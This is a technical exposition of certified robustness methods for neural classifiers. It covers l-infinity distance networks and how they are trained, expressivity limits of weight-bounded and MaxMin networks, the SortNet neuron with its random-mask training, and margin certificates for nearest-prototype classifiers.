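Distance neurons can compute this maximum. A neuron copies one entry of its input by using a stored vector that makes the difference in that entry much larger than in the others, then subtracting the excess through its bias. It outputs the larger of two entries by doing the same with both. Each layer has d neurons that carry the original input forward, one that helps build the current pyramid over several layers, and one that keeps the maximum so far.

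The construction is far too large to use. For inputs between 0 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, a grid with spacing 0.05 has 21 values per coordinate, which means 441 pyramids in two dimensions and about 10^4062 for a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem shows only that a large enough network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Networks that control their Lipschitz constant only by bounding their weights are more limited under ℓ∞. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance network can represent every Boolean function, but that shallow networks of one such weight-bounded type cannot.

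Classifying a finite dataset takes a much smaller network. Suppose each class's score is the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest training example of that class. These scores certify every point of an r-separated training set at radius r. Zhang and colleagues show in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that a two-layer distance network can reproduce these scores at every training point, with one hidden neuron per training example.

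The first layer stores the training examples and outputs the distance to each. The neuron for a class in the second layer stores a large constant C for each example of that class and 0 for every other example, and its bias is −C. This version uses the last layer's outputs as scores directly, without a change of sign. Suppose the vectors (0.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.5) are the only training examples of A and B, and C = 3.6. For the input (0.3, 0.5), the first layer outputs 0.1 and 0.6. The neuron for class A outputs

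max(|0.1 − 3.6|, |0.6 − 0|) − 3.6 = 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1,

and the neuron for class B outputs −0.6 in the same way. With several examples in a class, subtracting from C turns the smallest distance into the largest difference, so the maximum picks out the nearest example.

A deeper version spreads the examples over its layers. With n examples of dimension d, K classes and L layers, it needs at most n/(L − 1) + K + 2d neurons per hidden layer, with the first term rounded up. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and six layers, this bound is 16,154 neurons, about three times the width of the network the researchers trained. Interval bounds on ordinary networks cannot always match this perfect certification.

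The theorem concerns only memorised training data, and it would hold even for randomly labelled images, provided they were all more than 2r apart. A distance network's performance on unseen images depends on whether images of the same class are closer together in ℓ∞ than images of different classes, and on what the network learns beyond the stored examples.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for unseen data in the two-class case. For any δ between 0 and 1, the share of new inputs that an attacker can get misclassified within radius r is at most the share of training examples whose score clears the decision threshold by no more than r + δ, plus a term of order LW²/(δ√n) and some smaller terms. With L = 6 layers of W = 5,120 neurons and n = 50,000 training images, LW²/√n is about 700,000, even without constants and logarithmic factors. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives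 no information about networks of this size.

### Training with a smoother distance

Because the guarantee is already in place, training needs no simulated attacks. It only has to produce large margins, and Zhang and colleagues used the hinge loss for this purpose. For a threshold θ, the loss on a training image is

max(θ − margin, 0),

where the margin is now the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a misclassified image. The loss is zero once the margin reaches θ.

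Minimising this loss directly works badly. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much that weight affects the loss, but in an ℓ∞-distance neuron only the weight that differs most from its input has any effect. Zhang and colleagues observed that direct training updates fewer than 1% of the parameters in an epoch (one pass through the training data).

A rough count explains the figure. The hinge loss involves two scores, and each score depends on one weight per layer. In a six-layer network, one image therefore affects at most 12 weights. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images together affect at most 600,000 of roughly 121 million weights, or 0.5%. (The count ignores normalization, which makes images in the same batch depend on each other.)

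The main remedy replaces each ℓ∞ distance during training with an ℓp distance,

‖x − w‖p = (|x₁ − w₁|^p + … + |x_d − w_d|^p)^(1/p),

which approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows. Every entry now receives some gradient, in proportion to its difference raised to the power p − 1. When p = 8, an entry with half the largest difference receives 1/128 of the largest gradient. When p = 1,000, even an entry whose difference is only 1% smaller receives about 1/23,000.

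For CIFAR-10, training starts with 100 epochs at p = 8. Over the next 650 epochs, p rises exponentially to 1,000. The last 50 epochs use the true ℓ∞ distance, so the Lipschitz proof applies exactly to the finished network.

Three further steps adapt standard techniques to distance neurons:

- **Mean-shift normalization.** Distances are never negative, so outputs grow from layer to layer. With random Gaussian weights and a zero input, a first-layer neuron with d inputs outputs about √(2 ln d) on average. Ordinary batch normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but dividing by 0.1 would multiply the Lipschitz constant by ten. Zhang and colleagues only subtract the mean. In the finished network the mean is a fixed number, so it acts as a bias.
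- **Identity initialization.** In layers with as many outputs as inputs, the j-th weight of the j-th neuron starts at −10 and the rest are random. The largest difference is then usually xⱼ + 10, and subtracting the mean removes the constant, so the layer initially copies its input. Without this step, training accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 63.46% with eight layers to 58.72% with ten. With it, ten layers reach 68.84%, but test accuracy stays near 57% at every depth from five to ten layers.
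- **ℓp weight decay.** Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step, usually by penalising their squared ℓ2 norm. In a distance network, the ℓ2 norm of the weights does not control the size of the output. The replacement penalises the squared ℓp norm, with the same p as the neurons. As p grows, the penalty acts almost entirely on the largest weight.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 adds these steps to the ℓp relaxation one at a time. Certified accuracy is for radius 8/255.

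| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training with the ℓ∞ distance | 28.21% | 7.02% |
| ℓp relaxation | 55.63% | 32.56% |
| ℓp relaxation and identity initialization | 56.15% | 32.71% |
| The same with ordinary ℓ2 weight decay | 53.64% | 29.01% |
| The same with ℓp weight decay | 56.80% | 33.30% |

The relaxation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Ordinary weight decay lowers certified accuracy by almost four points, while the ℓp version raises it by about half a point.

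### Why the first training scheme fell short

A margin of 16/255 is enough to certify a radius of 8/255, but the first training scheme used a hinge threshold of 80/255, five times as large. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang and colleagues found that only 1.62% of the training images had margins above the threshold in the trained CIFAR-10 network. Training for 4,000 epochs instead of 800 still left the share below 2.5%.

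When almost every margin is below θ, the loss is essentially θ minus the average margin. The threshold then does not affect the gradient, and training raises the average margin regardless of the radius of interest. Raising a margin from 20/255 to 30/255 lowers the loss as much as raising one from 10/255 to 20/255, although only the second change adds a certificate at 8/255.

Some images also cannot reach a threshold of 80/255 ≈ 0.314. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give them margins that average more than D. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart. Lowering the threshold below about 48/255 reduced certified accuracy even on the training images, although a lower threshold should have helped.

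Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the ℓp relaxation. An ℓp-distance neuron can change by up to ‖δ‖p, which is at most d^(1/p) × ‖δ‖∞ for a neuron with d inputs. A network of L such layers therefore has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of up to d^(L/p). In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has 3,072 inputs and the other five have 5,120 each. At p = 8, the bound is

3,072^(1/8) × 5,120^(5/8) ≈ 568.

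At p = 1,000, the same calculation gives about 1.05. Early in training, a margin of 80/255 might therefore guarantee a radius of only 0.07/255. The hinge loss stops increasing a margin once it passes the threshold, even though the image may still lie very close to the decision boundary. The margins shrink sharply as p rises, but by then the gradients are too sparse to enlarge them again. A high threshold partly compensates by keeping the loss active for longer at the start.

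The upper bound of 568 could have been very loose, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the network's sensitivity. They set p back to 8 in a trained network and searched for the input change of at most 1/255 that moved its scores the most. The scores moved 123.5 times as much as the input on average over the test images, and up to 168.4 times as much, so the real sensitivity was also far above 1. The fault never invalidated a certificate, because the finished network uses ℓ∞ distances, but it left certified accuracy lower than the architecture could achieve.

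### The replacement loss

The second scheme keeps the relaxation and the architecture but changes the loss. If m is the margin of a training image, the new loss is

λ × cross-entropy(s × scores) + min(max(1 − m/θ, 0), 1).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps decreasing however large the margin gets, so it remains useful when the network's Lipschitz constant is large and unknown. It is sensitive to the overall scale of the scores, which an ordinary network can adjust in its last layer. A distance network cannot scale its outputs, so the loss multiplies them by a learned number s. After training, s is unnecessary because multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change the prediction.

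The second term is a clipped hinge loss. With θ = 48/255, a correctly classified image with a margin of 24/255 has a loss of 0.5. Every misclassified image has a loss of 1, so only correctly classified images contribute to this term's gradient, and the cross-entropy term provides the gradient for misclassified ones. Clipping also makes the loss track certified accuracy more closely, since slightly wrong and very wrong predictions count the same in certified accuracy.

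The weight λ shifts training from the first term to the second. For a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it starts at 0.1, falls exponentially to 0.0005 while p rises, and is zero in the final epochs. Both training schemes use the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, with the same two changes to the software's default settings. Adam gives less weight to old gradients because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, gradients from a much smaller p belong to a different function. The small constant in Adam's denominator is also lower, because the default value would outweigh the tiny gradients at large p.

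With the new loss, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. The new network trained for 1,300 epochs instead of 800, but longer training explains little of the gain, since 800 epochs already gave 39.61%. Alone, with separately tuned settings, the hinge loss reached only 33.30% and cross-entropy 33.23%. Combining the two with a fixed λ gave 39.24%, but the result depended heavily on λ. At λ = 0, the network did no better than chance, because the clipped loss gives no gradient on misclassified images.

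The gain is larger at larger radii. Certified accuracy rose from 50.94% to 54.12% at 2/255 and from 19.28% to 29.04% at 16/255, where clean accuracy fell from 55.05% to 48.50%. The relaxed network is about as sensitive with the new loss as before, with an average factor of 121.5 in the same test at p = 8. The loss works because it does not rely on a fixed margin threshold early in training, when that threshold is a poor indicator of robustness.

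A 100-step gradient-based attack left 41.84% of the test images correctly classified at radius 8/255, less than two points above the certified accuracy. A tighter certification method could therefore add at most about two points for these networks. Most of the images that fail to count toward certified accuracy are either misclassified without an attack or become misclassified under one.

### Adding other components

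Before the new loss, the best results came from a hybrid. Zhang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the distance network with a small ordinary network that had 512 hidden neurons and one output per class. The ordinary network can magnify small differences, so the margin certificate no longer applies to the whole model.

The certificate for the hybrid has two steps. First, the distance network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so changing the input by at most ε changes each of the network's outputs by at most ε. The inputs to the head therefore lie in a box with a known centre and half-width ε. Second, interval bound propagation carries this box through the head, which has only two layers, so little looseness accumulates.

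The bounds are tighter if the last step bounds the difference between two class scores directly. Suppose the head's hidden value z lies between 1 and 1.2, and the two scores are 4z and 3.5z. Bounding the scores separately puts the first at no less than 4 and the second at no more than 4.2, which only guarantees that the difference is at least −0.2. Merging the subtraction into the final layer's weights gives the difference as 0.5z, which is at least 0.5.

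The hybrid trains on its worst-case scores, with the same schedule for p in the distance layers. On CIFAR-10 it certified 35.42% at 8/255, versus 33.30% for the pure distance network under the first scheme, but clean accuracy dropped from 56.80% to 50.80%. A convolutional hybrid, which processes local patches of the image, took more than four times the computation and certified slightly less, 34.30%. The hybrid also needs a new interval calculation for each radius, whereas one margin gives the pure network's certified radius directly. The pure network later reached 40.06% without ordinary layers, which suggests that much of the hybrid's advantage came from avoiding the weaknesses of the first training scheme.

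Another component can also come before the distance network, as long as its Lipschitz constant is known. In *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025) classify point clouds by their shape. They compute a persistence diagram, which records the scales at which features such as loops appear and disappear as nearby points are joined. A learned function then turns the diagram into a vector. If two diagrams are a distance t apart, their vectors differ by at most Kt in ℓ∞, for a known constant K. A distance network takes this vector as input, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2K.

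The radius measures changes to the persistence diagram in bottleneck distance, the largest shift needed to match the features of one diagram to those of another. On ORBIT5K, a benchmark of point clouds, the model has 79.6% clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is 78.8% at radius 0.01, 74.6% at 0.1 and 51.3% at 1. Agerberg and colleagues compared it with Perslay, a neural network for persistence diagrams that has no Lipschitz constraint. Perslay had 84.4% clean accuracy, but an attack with a radius of 0.00001 reduced this to 27.4%.

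## SortNet and the limits of weight-bounded networks under ℓ∞

Replacing neurons with distances is one way to make a network 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. A more obvious way is to keep the ordinary weighted sums and limit the weights. Since ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞, a layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ exactly when the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. The activation function, which acts on each neuron's sum separately, must also be 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU and the absolute value are.

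The margin certificate holds for any network built this way. But Zhang and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that the certified radius must be tiny on some very simple tasks.

### Why averaging dilutes a decisive input

The logical OR of several inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1 if at least one input is 1. With four inputs, a neuron that treats them all alike can give each a weight of at most 1/4. With this maximum weight, it outputs 0 when all the inputs are 0 and 0.25 when exactly one is 1. The best threshold is halfway between these outputs, at 0.125, and an attacker can reach it from the all-zero input by raising every entry by 0.125.

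The neuron could instead put all its weight on one input. Its output would then change by 1 when that input changes, but it wouldn't depend on the other three. Later layers can't restore the lost contrast, because their weights have the same limit and a 1-Lipschitz activation never increases the difference between two values.

The maximum of the four inputs does not have this problem. It is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, since changing each input by at most ε changes the maximum by at most ε. On binary inputs, it is 1 if any input is 1 and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1/2, an attacker has to change some input by at least 1/2 to flip the classification. The minimum gives the same guarantee for logical AND, which is 1 only if all inputs are 1.

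### A certified radius of at most 1/(2d)

OR, AND, majority and parity are symmetric Boolean functions, meaning that their values depend only on how many of the inputs are 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every non-constant symmetric function of d inputs, there is a dataset on which no weight-bounded network can certify every point at a radius above 1/(2d). This holds for any depth, width or activation function.

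Other classifiers can achieve a much larger radius. Any two different points whose entries are all 0 or 1 are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a nearest-neighbour classifier certifies all such points at radius 1/2. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit for weight-bounded networks is 1/1,568, or about 0.0006. That is roughly a sixth of 1/255, the smallest change to a pixel value in an ordinary image file.

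The proof adds up the changes a network can pass on. For OR, it uses d pairs of inputs, each consisting of the all-zero input and an input with a single 1.

1. In a first-layer neuron, the two inputs of the i-th pair give outputs at most |wᵢ| apart. Over all d pairs, these differences add up to at most 1.
2. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such neurons, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Its differences over the d pairs therefore also add up to at most 1, and so on through the network.
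3. Each of the two class scores obeys the same bound, so together they change by at most 2 over all the pairs. In at least one pair, they change by at most 2/d.
4. The two inputs in that pair have different labels, so if the network classifies both correctly, their margins add up to at most 2/d. One margin is therefore at most 1/d, and half of it is 1/(2d).

For other symmetric functions, the proof uses a number of ones at which the label changes and pairs inputs on either side of that change that differ in a single entry. By symmetry, each entry is the one that differs in 1/d of the pairs, and the rest of the argument is the same. The bound is exact because a network that averages its inputs and applies a suitable zigzag activation certifies a radius of 1/(2d) for any symmetric function.

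For OR, the dataset has only d + 1 points. For majority, the dataset in this proof grows exponentially with d, but Zhang and colleagues also show that at most d + 1 points are enough to limit the radius to 1/d for any non-constant symmetric function.

The theorem limits only the certificate, and the classifier itself may be far more robust. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the maximum exactly and compare it with 1/2, which gives a true radius of 1/2 at every point of the OR dataset. Scaling down the weights, and the biases to match, brings this network within the weight limit without changing any prediction. But it also shrinks the margins, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d) for at least one point in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues expect that bounding the Lipschitz constant more carefully than by stacking 1-Lipschitz layers could avoid this limit, though certification would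 be slower.

The theorem also describes a worst case over datasets. If the label depends on one known pixel, a weight-bounded network can put all its weight on that pixel and certify a radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why such networks give poor certificates on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white. The explanation is plausible, but recognising a digit is not a symmetric function of the pixels, so the theorem implies no particular limit for MNIST.

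### Order statistics are out of reach

The maximum and the minimum belong to the order statistics, the k-th largest entries of a vector, all of which are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. When the entries are 0 or 1, the k-th largest is 1 exactly when at least k entries are 1. The argument about pairs therefore applies again. In at least one pair, the output of a weight-bounded network changes by at most 1/d, while the order statistic changes by 1. The network's errors at those two points add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least

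1/2 − 1/(2d).

A network that outputs 1/2 for every input is never wrong by more than 1/2 on entries between 0 and 1. With 784 inputs, the best weight-bounded network improves on this by about 0.0006. With two inputs, the worst-case error is at least 1/4, and the function 1/4 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 attains this bound for the maximum. It outputs 1/4, 3/4 and 5/4 when zero, one and two of the inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, where the correct values are 0, 1 and 1. Every weight-bounded network also has an error of at least 1/20 throughout some cube with sides of at least 1/10, so the large errors are not confined to isolated points.

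In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) had earlier attributed the problem to the activation function. They considered networks with weights bounded for ℓ2 and activations that never decrease, such as ReLU, and proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the function it computes is linear. Such a network therefore cannot compute even the absolute value. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so the gradient can keep its full length only if every neuron that matters is active. In their experiments, most neurons in ReLU networks with bounded weights were active most of the time, which left the networks little capacity for nonlinear functions.

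An activation with slopes of only 1 and −1, such as the absolute value, avoids this loss, but the ℓ∞ theorems still apply to it. Neumayer and colleagues showed in 2022 that an activation with three linear pieces lets a weight-bounded network approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, but they left open whether this holds in higher dimensions. The order-statistic theorem shows that it does not hold under ℓ∞ in two or more dimensions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the weighted sum, which cannot perform basic logical operations when its weights are bounded.

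### GroupSort and MaxMin

Anil and colleagues designed a different activation, GroupSort, to keep gradients from shrinking. It splits a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it preserves the gradient's length in every norm. Each sorted entry is an order statistic of its group, so the layer remains 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. GroupSort also lets the network directly compute the functions that weighted sums cannot approximate. The theorems above do not cover it because it acts on several neurons at once.

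The group can be the entire layer, but sorting thousands of values is slow, and Anil and colleagues report that such networks are often harder to train. A more practical form, MaxMin, sorts values in pairs, replacing each pair with its larger and its smaller value. MaxMin networks can in principle still sort a whole vector by repeatedly swapping neighbouring entries, but each round of swaps takes another layer, so the network may have to be deep.

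Zhang and colleagues calculate how deep. A MaxMin output depends on two weighted sums instead of one, so each round of sorting can double the total change over the pairs. A network with M layers has M − 1 such rounds. Whatever its width, its error on any order statistic is, at some point, at least

1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

For 784 inputs, this is about 0.495 with four layers and stays above zero with up to ten. The depth therefore has to exceed log₂ d. A depth proportional to log₂ d is enough, because known sorting procedures of that depth work only by comparing pairs.

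Representing every Boolean function of d inputs takes a depth proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues show that if a MaxMin network represents a Boolean function, another network of the same shape can represent it with at most one non-zero weight per neuron, equal to 1 or −1. Each weighted sum then copies or negates at most one input, so the network reduces to a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. Such a circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M must grow at least in proportion to d. A depth of d + ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 is enough for all Boolean functions of d inputs.

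The MaxMin networks that researchers had trained by 2022 had at most four layers, because deeper ones are hard to optimise. On MNIST, one with 97.0% clean accuracy has a certified accuracy of 79.0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 but only 2.0% at 0.3, where ℓ∞-distance networks exceed 92%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the limited expressive power of shallow MaxMin networks. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, since the networks were also trained differently. A loose certificate explains at most part of the drop, because a gradient-based attack at radius 0.3 reduced the MaxMin network's accuracy from 97.0% to 34.0%.

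### Two layers of distance neurons

An ℓ∞-distance network needs only two layers to represent any Boolean function or order statistic exactly. Its neurons can compute the OR of any selection of inputs, including negated ones. To do this, a neuron uses a weight of −1 for each unchanged input, 2 for each negated input and 1/2 for each ignored input, with a bias of −1.

For "x₁ or not x₂", the stored vector is (−1, 2). The statement is false only for the input (0, 1), which differs from the stored vector by 1 in both entries, so the neuron outputs 1 − 1 = 0. Every other input differs from the stored vector by 2 in at least one entry, so the neuron outputs 2 − 1 = 1.

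Every Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs, and each AND is the negation of an OR of negated inputs. The first layer computes these inner ORs, and a neuron in the second layer takes the OR of their negations. Order statistics have a similar form, since the k-th largest entry is the maximum, over all groups of k entries, of the smallest entry in each group.

This construction can need an enormous width. For the median of 784 entries, the first layer has one neuron for every group of 392 entries, or about 10^234 neurons. With more layers, a distance network of manageable size can compute the median by sorting. The advantage over MaxMin networks is that distance networks do not need depth in principle, whereas no MaxMin network with ten or fewer layers can compute this median at any width.

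### The SortNet neuron

GroupSort uses all the order statistics of small groups, and a distance neuron uses only the maximum, but over its whole input. Zhang and colleagues combined the two designs in SortNet, whose neurons compute

y = w · sort(σ(x + b)), with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

A SortNet neuron adds a separate bias to each input entry, applies a 1-Lipschitz activation σ, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. The weights are assigned by rank instead of input position, so w₁ always multiplies the largest value. Each of the four steps is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so the whole network is too, and the margin certificate applies.

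A distance neuron is the special case in which σ is the absolute value, b is minus the stored vector and w = (1, 0, …, 0). The neuron then outputs the largest value of |xᵢ + bᵢ|, which is the ℓ∞ distance. (The bias that a distance neuron adds to its output moves into the next layer.)

GroupSort is also a special case, in which σ leaves its input unchanged. Large biases keep the groups apart while the neuron sorts the whole vector. For example, with groups of two, subtracting 100 from the last two entries of (2, 5, 4, 9) gives (2, 5, −96, −91), which sorts to (5, 2, −91, −96). Adding 100 back to the last two gives (5, 2, 9, 4), the same as sorting each pair separately. In a network, the next layer's biases make this correction.

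Each SortNet neuron has its own biases and therefore its own sorted order, whereas all neurons that read a group in a GroupSort layer share one sorted result. Without affecting the other neurons, a large bias can put a chosen entry first, and a very negative bias can put it last, where a zero weight can remove it.

### Replacing the sort with a random mask

Sorting thousands of values in every neuron would be too slow for training. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fixing the weights as a geometric series,

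wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

The weights add up to 1 − ρ^d, so they satisfy the weight limit. The network then learns only its biases, and ρ sets how quickly the weights fall from one rank to the next. At ρ = 0 only the maximum counts, which gives a distance network if σ is the absolute value.

With these weights, a random mask can estimate the neuron's output. The mask keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise sets it to zero, and the neuron outputs the maximum of the masked values. The values must be nonnegative, which the absolute-value activation guarantees. The k-th largest value is the maximum exactly when the mask keeps it and removes the k − 1 values above it. This happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), which is the weight of the k-th rank. The average of the maximum over all masks therefore equals the weighted sum of the sorted values.

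Take the values (3, 1, 2) and ρ = 0.5. The sorted order is 3, 2, 1 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the neuron's output is

0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 = 2.125.

There are eight equally likely masks. Four of them keep the 3, so the maximum is 3. Two remove the 3 and keep the 2, one keeps only the 1, and one removes everything and gives 0. The average is (4 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 + 0)/8 = 17/8 = 2.125.

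The estimate is unbiased for a single neuron whose inputs are fixed. It is generally biased for a deep network, because the next layer takes a maximum of noisy values, and the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The certificate doesn't depend on the estimate, since the finished network uses no random masks.

During training, each mask leaves a smaller distance network, in which the smooth ℓp relaxation works as before. The masks apply to the hidden neurons but not to the input image. Between two masked layers, training can skip both the removed inputs and the neurons that the next mask removes, which reduces the work to (1 − ρ)² of the full amount, about half at ρ = 0.3. Each group of 32 images shares a mask to suit graphics processors.

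After training, the network must compute the ordered sum itself, but the weights fall so quickly that Zhang and colleagues keep only the ten largest values. The error per neuron is at most ρ^10 times the largest value, or about six millionths of it at ρ = 0.3. Dropping the other weights only lowers their sum, so the shortened network is still 1-Lipschitz and its certificates are valid without correction.

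### How much the other order statistics add

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the extra order statistics help on CIFAR-10 by varying ρ from 0 to 0.5, with eight training runs for each value. They ran the test at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, both for SortNet alone and for SortNet followed by a small ordinary network. In all four cases a middle value worked best. Certified accuracy typically peaked near ρ = 0.3, often more than five points above the result at ρ = 0.

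Zhang and colleagues credit the gain to the additional order statistics, but ρ also sets how many neurons the mask removes during training. Randomly removing neurons, known as dropout, is a well-known way to reduce overfitting, and they mention that the masks may help in this way. At ρ = 0 there is no masking, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Training a distance network with similar masks, then using the plain maximum after training, would help to tell them apart.

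The comparison also uses a single training method, which omits the initialization and weight decay developed for distance networks. With its own best training scheme, the distance network comes within a third of a point of SortNet's best run at 8/255, though SortNet still leads by about two and a half points at 2/255. The five-point gains therefore overstate SortNet's advantage over a well-tuned distance network.

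### Open limits and later work

Zhang and colleagues list several limits of their work. They choose ρ by trial for each task and use the same value throughout the network. Learning a separate ρ for each neuron would be more flexible, but the gradient with respect to ρ is complicated to compute because ρ controls the random masks. They also have no efficient way to train general SortNets with freely learned weights.

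SortNet also lacks a design suited to images. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of an image, while the main SortNet models connect every neuron to every pixel. A larger model for ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels is partly convolutional, but its filters cover 60 × 60 pixels and move in steps of four. Each filter is therefore applied at only four positions, which overlap almost completely, so the model does little of the local processing that makes convolutions useful.

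The impossibility results themselves do not carry over to ℓ2. The larger of two values a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. A network can compute it by rotating the pair through 45 degrees to

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2),

taking the absolute value of the second entry and rotating back. (A large bias can protect the first entry from the activation.) Rotations preserve Euclidean length, so they satisfy the ℓ2 weight limit. Anil and colleagues show that under this limit the absolute value is as expressive as MaxMin. In ℓ∞, each row of the rotation has absolute weights that add up to √2. Scaling both rotations down to meet the limit would halve the result.

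Later designs for ℓ2 have therefore avoided sorting. For example, Hu and colleagues use a variant of the absolute value in LipNeXt. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes an activation with three linear pieces and compares it with MaxMin at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but cautions that greater expressive power does not necessarily raise certified accuracy. Under ℓ∞, the 1/(2d) limit would still apply to such an activation because it acts on one neuron at a time.

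As of 2022, no one had proved that MaxMin networks with ℓ2-bounded weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves universal approximation for a related family of networks and shows that a width of d + 3 is enough. These networks are built from residual layers, which add a correction to their input.

Sorting networks bounded for ℓ∞ can also certify robustness under ℓ2 if the weight limit on the first layer changes. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses a mixed norm to limit each first-layer neuron's weights to a Euclidean length of at most 1, so no output of that layer can change by more than the Euclidean distance the input moves. If the later layers keep the ℓ∞ limit, half the margin is a certified ℓ2 radius.

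Most recent work on Lipschitz networks concerns ℓ2. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues call stacking 1-Lipschitz layers by far the most common design, and they measure linear layers by their largest singular value, which is their ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use SortNet as a ready-made classifier with a known Lipschitz constant in a system that detects and refuses attacked inputs. If a change of size at most ε has flipped the prediction, the changed input lies within ε of a differently classified point, so its certified radius is at most ε. Refusing every input with a certified radius of at most ε therefore catches every successful attack within ε. On CIFAR-10 with SortNet, their detector has a guaranteed detection rate of 100%, but it also refuses unperturbed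 images whose margins are small.

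## Nearest-neighbour and nearest-prototype classifiers

Deep distance networks need ℓ∞ distances, but a classifier with a single layer of distances can use any norm. The simplest such classifier is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the whole training set and gives an input the label of the closest stored example. A nearest-prototype classifier stores fewer points, called prototypes, whose positions it usually learns, and gives an input the label of the nearest one.

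Each stored point has a cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other stored point. With Euclidean distance, the boundary between two cells is flat. Since ‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖², comparing two squared distances cancels ‖x‖² and leaves a linear condition on x. The cells are therefore convex polyhedra and form a Voronoi diagram. The decision boundary consists of the boundaries between cells with different labels. The exact robustness of a prediction is the distance from the input to the nearest cell of another class.

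### The hypothesis margin

Let d₊ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of the predicted class and d₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. By the triangle inequality, a change δ moves each distance by at most ‖δ‖, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖ is smaller than

(d₋ − d₊)/2.

This quantity is the hypothesis margin, a name that originally referred to how far the prototypes could move without changing an input's label. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, prove that the formula gives exactly that distance and is also a lower bound on the input's distance to the decision boundary. The classifier already computes both distances in the formula to make its prediction, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

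The proof works for any seminorm. A seminorm obeys the triangle inequality and scales like a norm, but it can be zero for a nonzero vector. One example is ‖Qx‖2, where Q is a learned matrix that weights the features. If Q ignores a feature, changes to that feature don't affect the distances, so the certificate covers unlimited changes to it. However, the certified radius is measured in the seminorm. Converting it to an ℓ2 radius requires dividing by the largest factor by which Q stretches a vector, and the result may be small.

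*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) extends the result to any symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The inputs need not be vectors. For example, the same certificate holds for a classifier that compares words by edit distance, the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one word into the other.

### The exact distance between two prototypes

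With Euclidean distance and only two prototypes, the exact radius has a formula too. Let a be the prototype of the predicted class and b its rival. The changed input x + δ reaches the boundary when it is equally far from both. Expanding the squared distances cancels ‖δ‖² and gives

2δ·(b − a) = ‖x − b‖2² − ‖x − a‖2².

This condition is linear in δ, so the exact ℓp radius follows from the formula for linear classifiers, with the dual norm ‖·‖q in the denominator:

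(‖x − b‖2² − ‖x − a‖2²) / (2‖b − a‖q).

For x = (1, 1), a = (0, 0) and b = (4, 0), the squared distances from x to a and b are 2 and 10, so the exact ℓ2 radius is (10 − 2)/(2 × 4) = 1.0. This matches the distance from x to the boundary, the vertical line through (2, 0). The hypothesis margin is (√10 − √2)/2 ≈ 0.87.

Factoring the difference of squares shows how the two are related:

exact ℓ2 radius = hypothesis margin × (d₋ + d₊)/‖b − a‖2.

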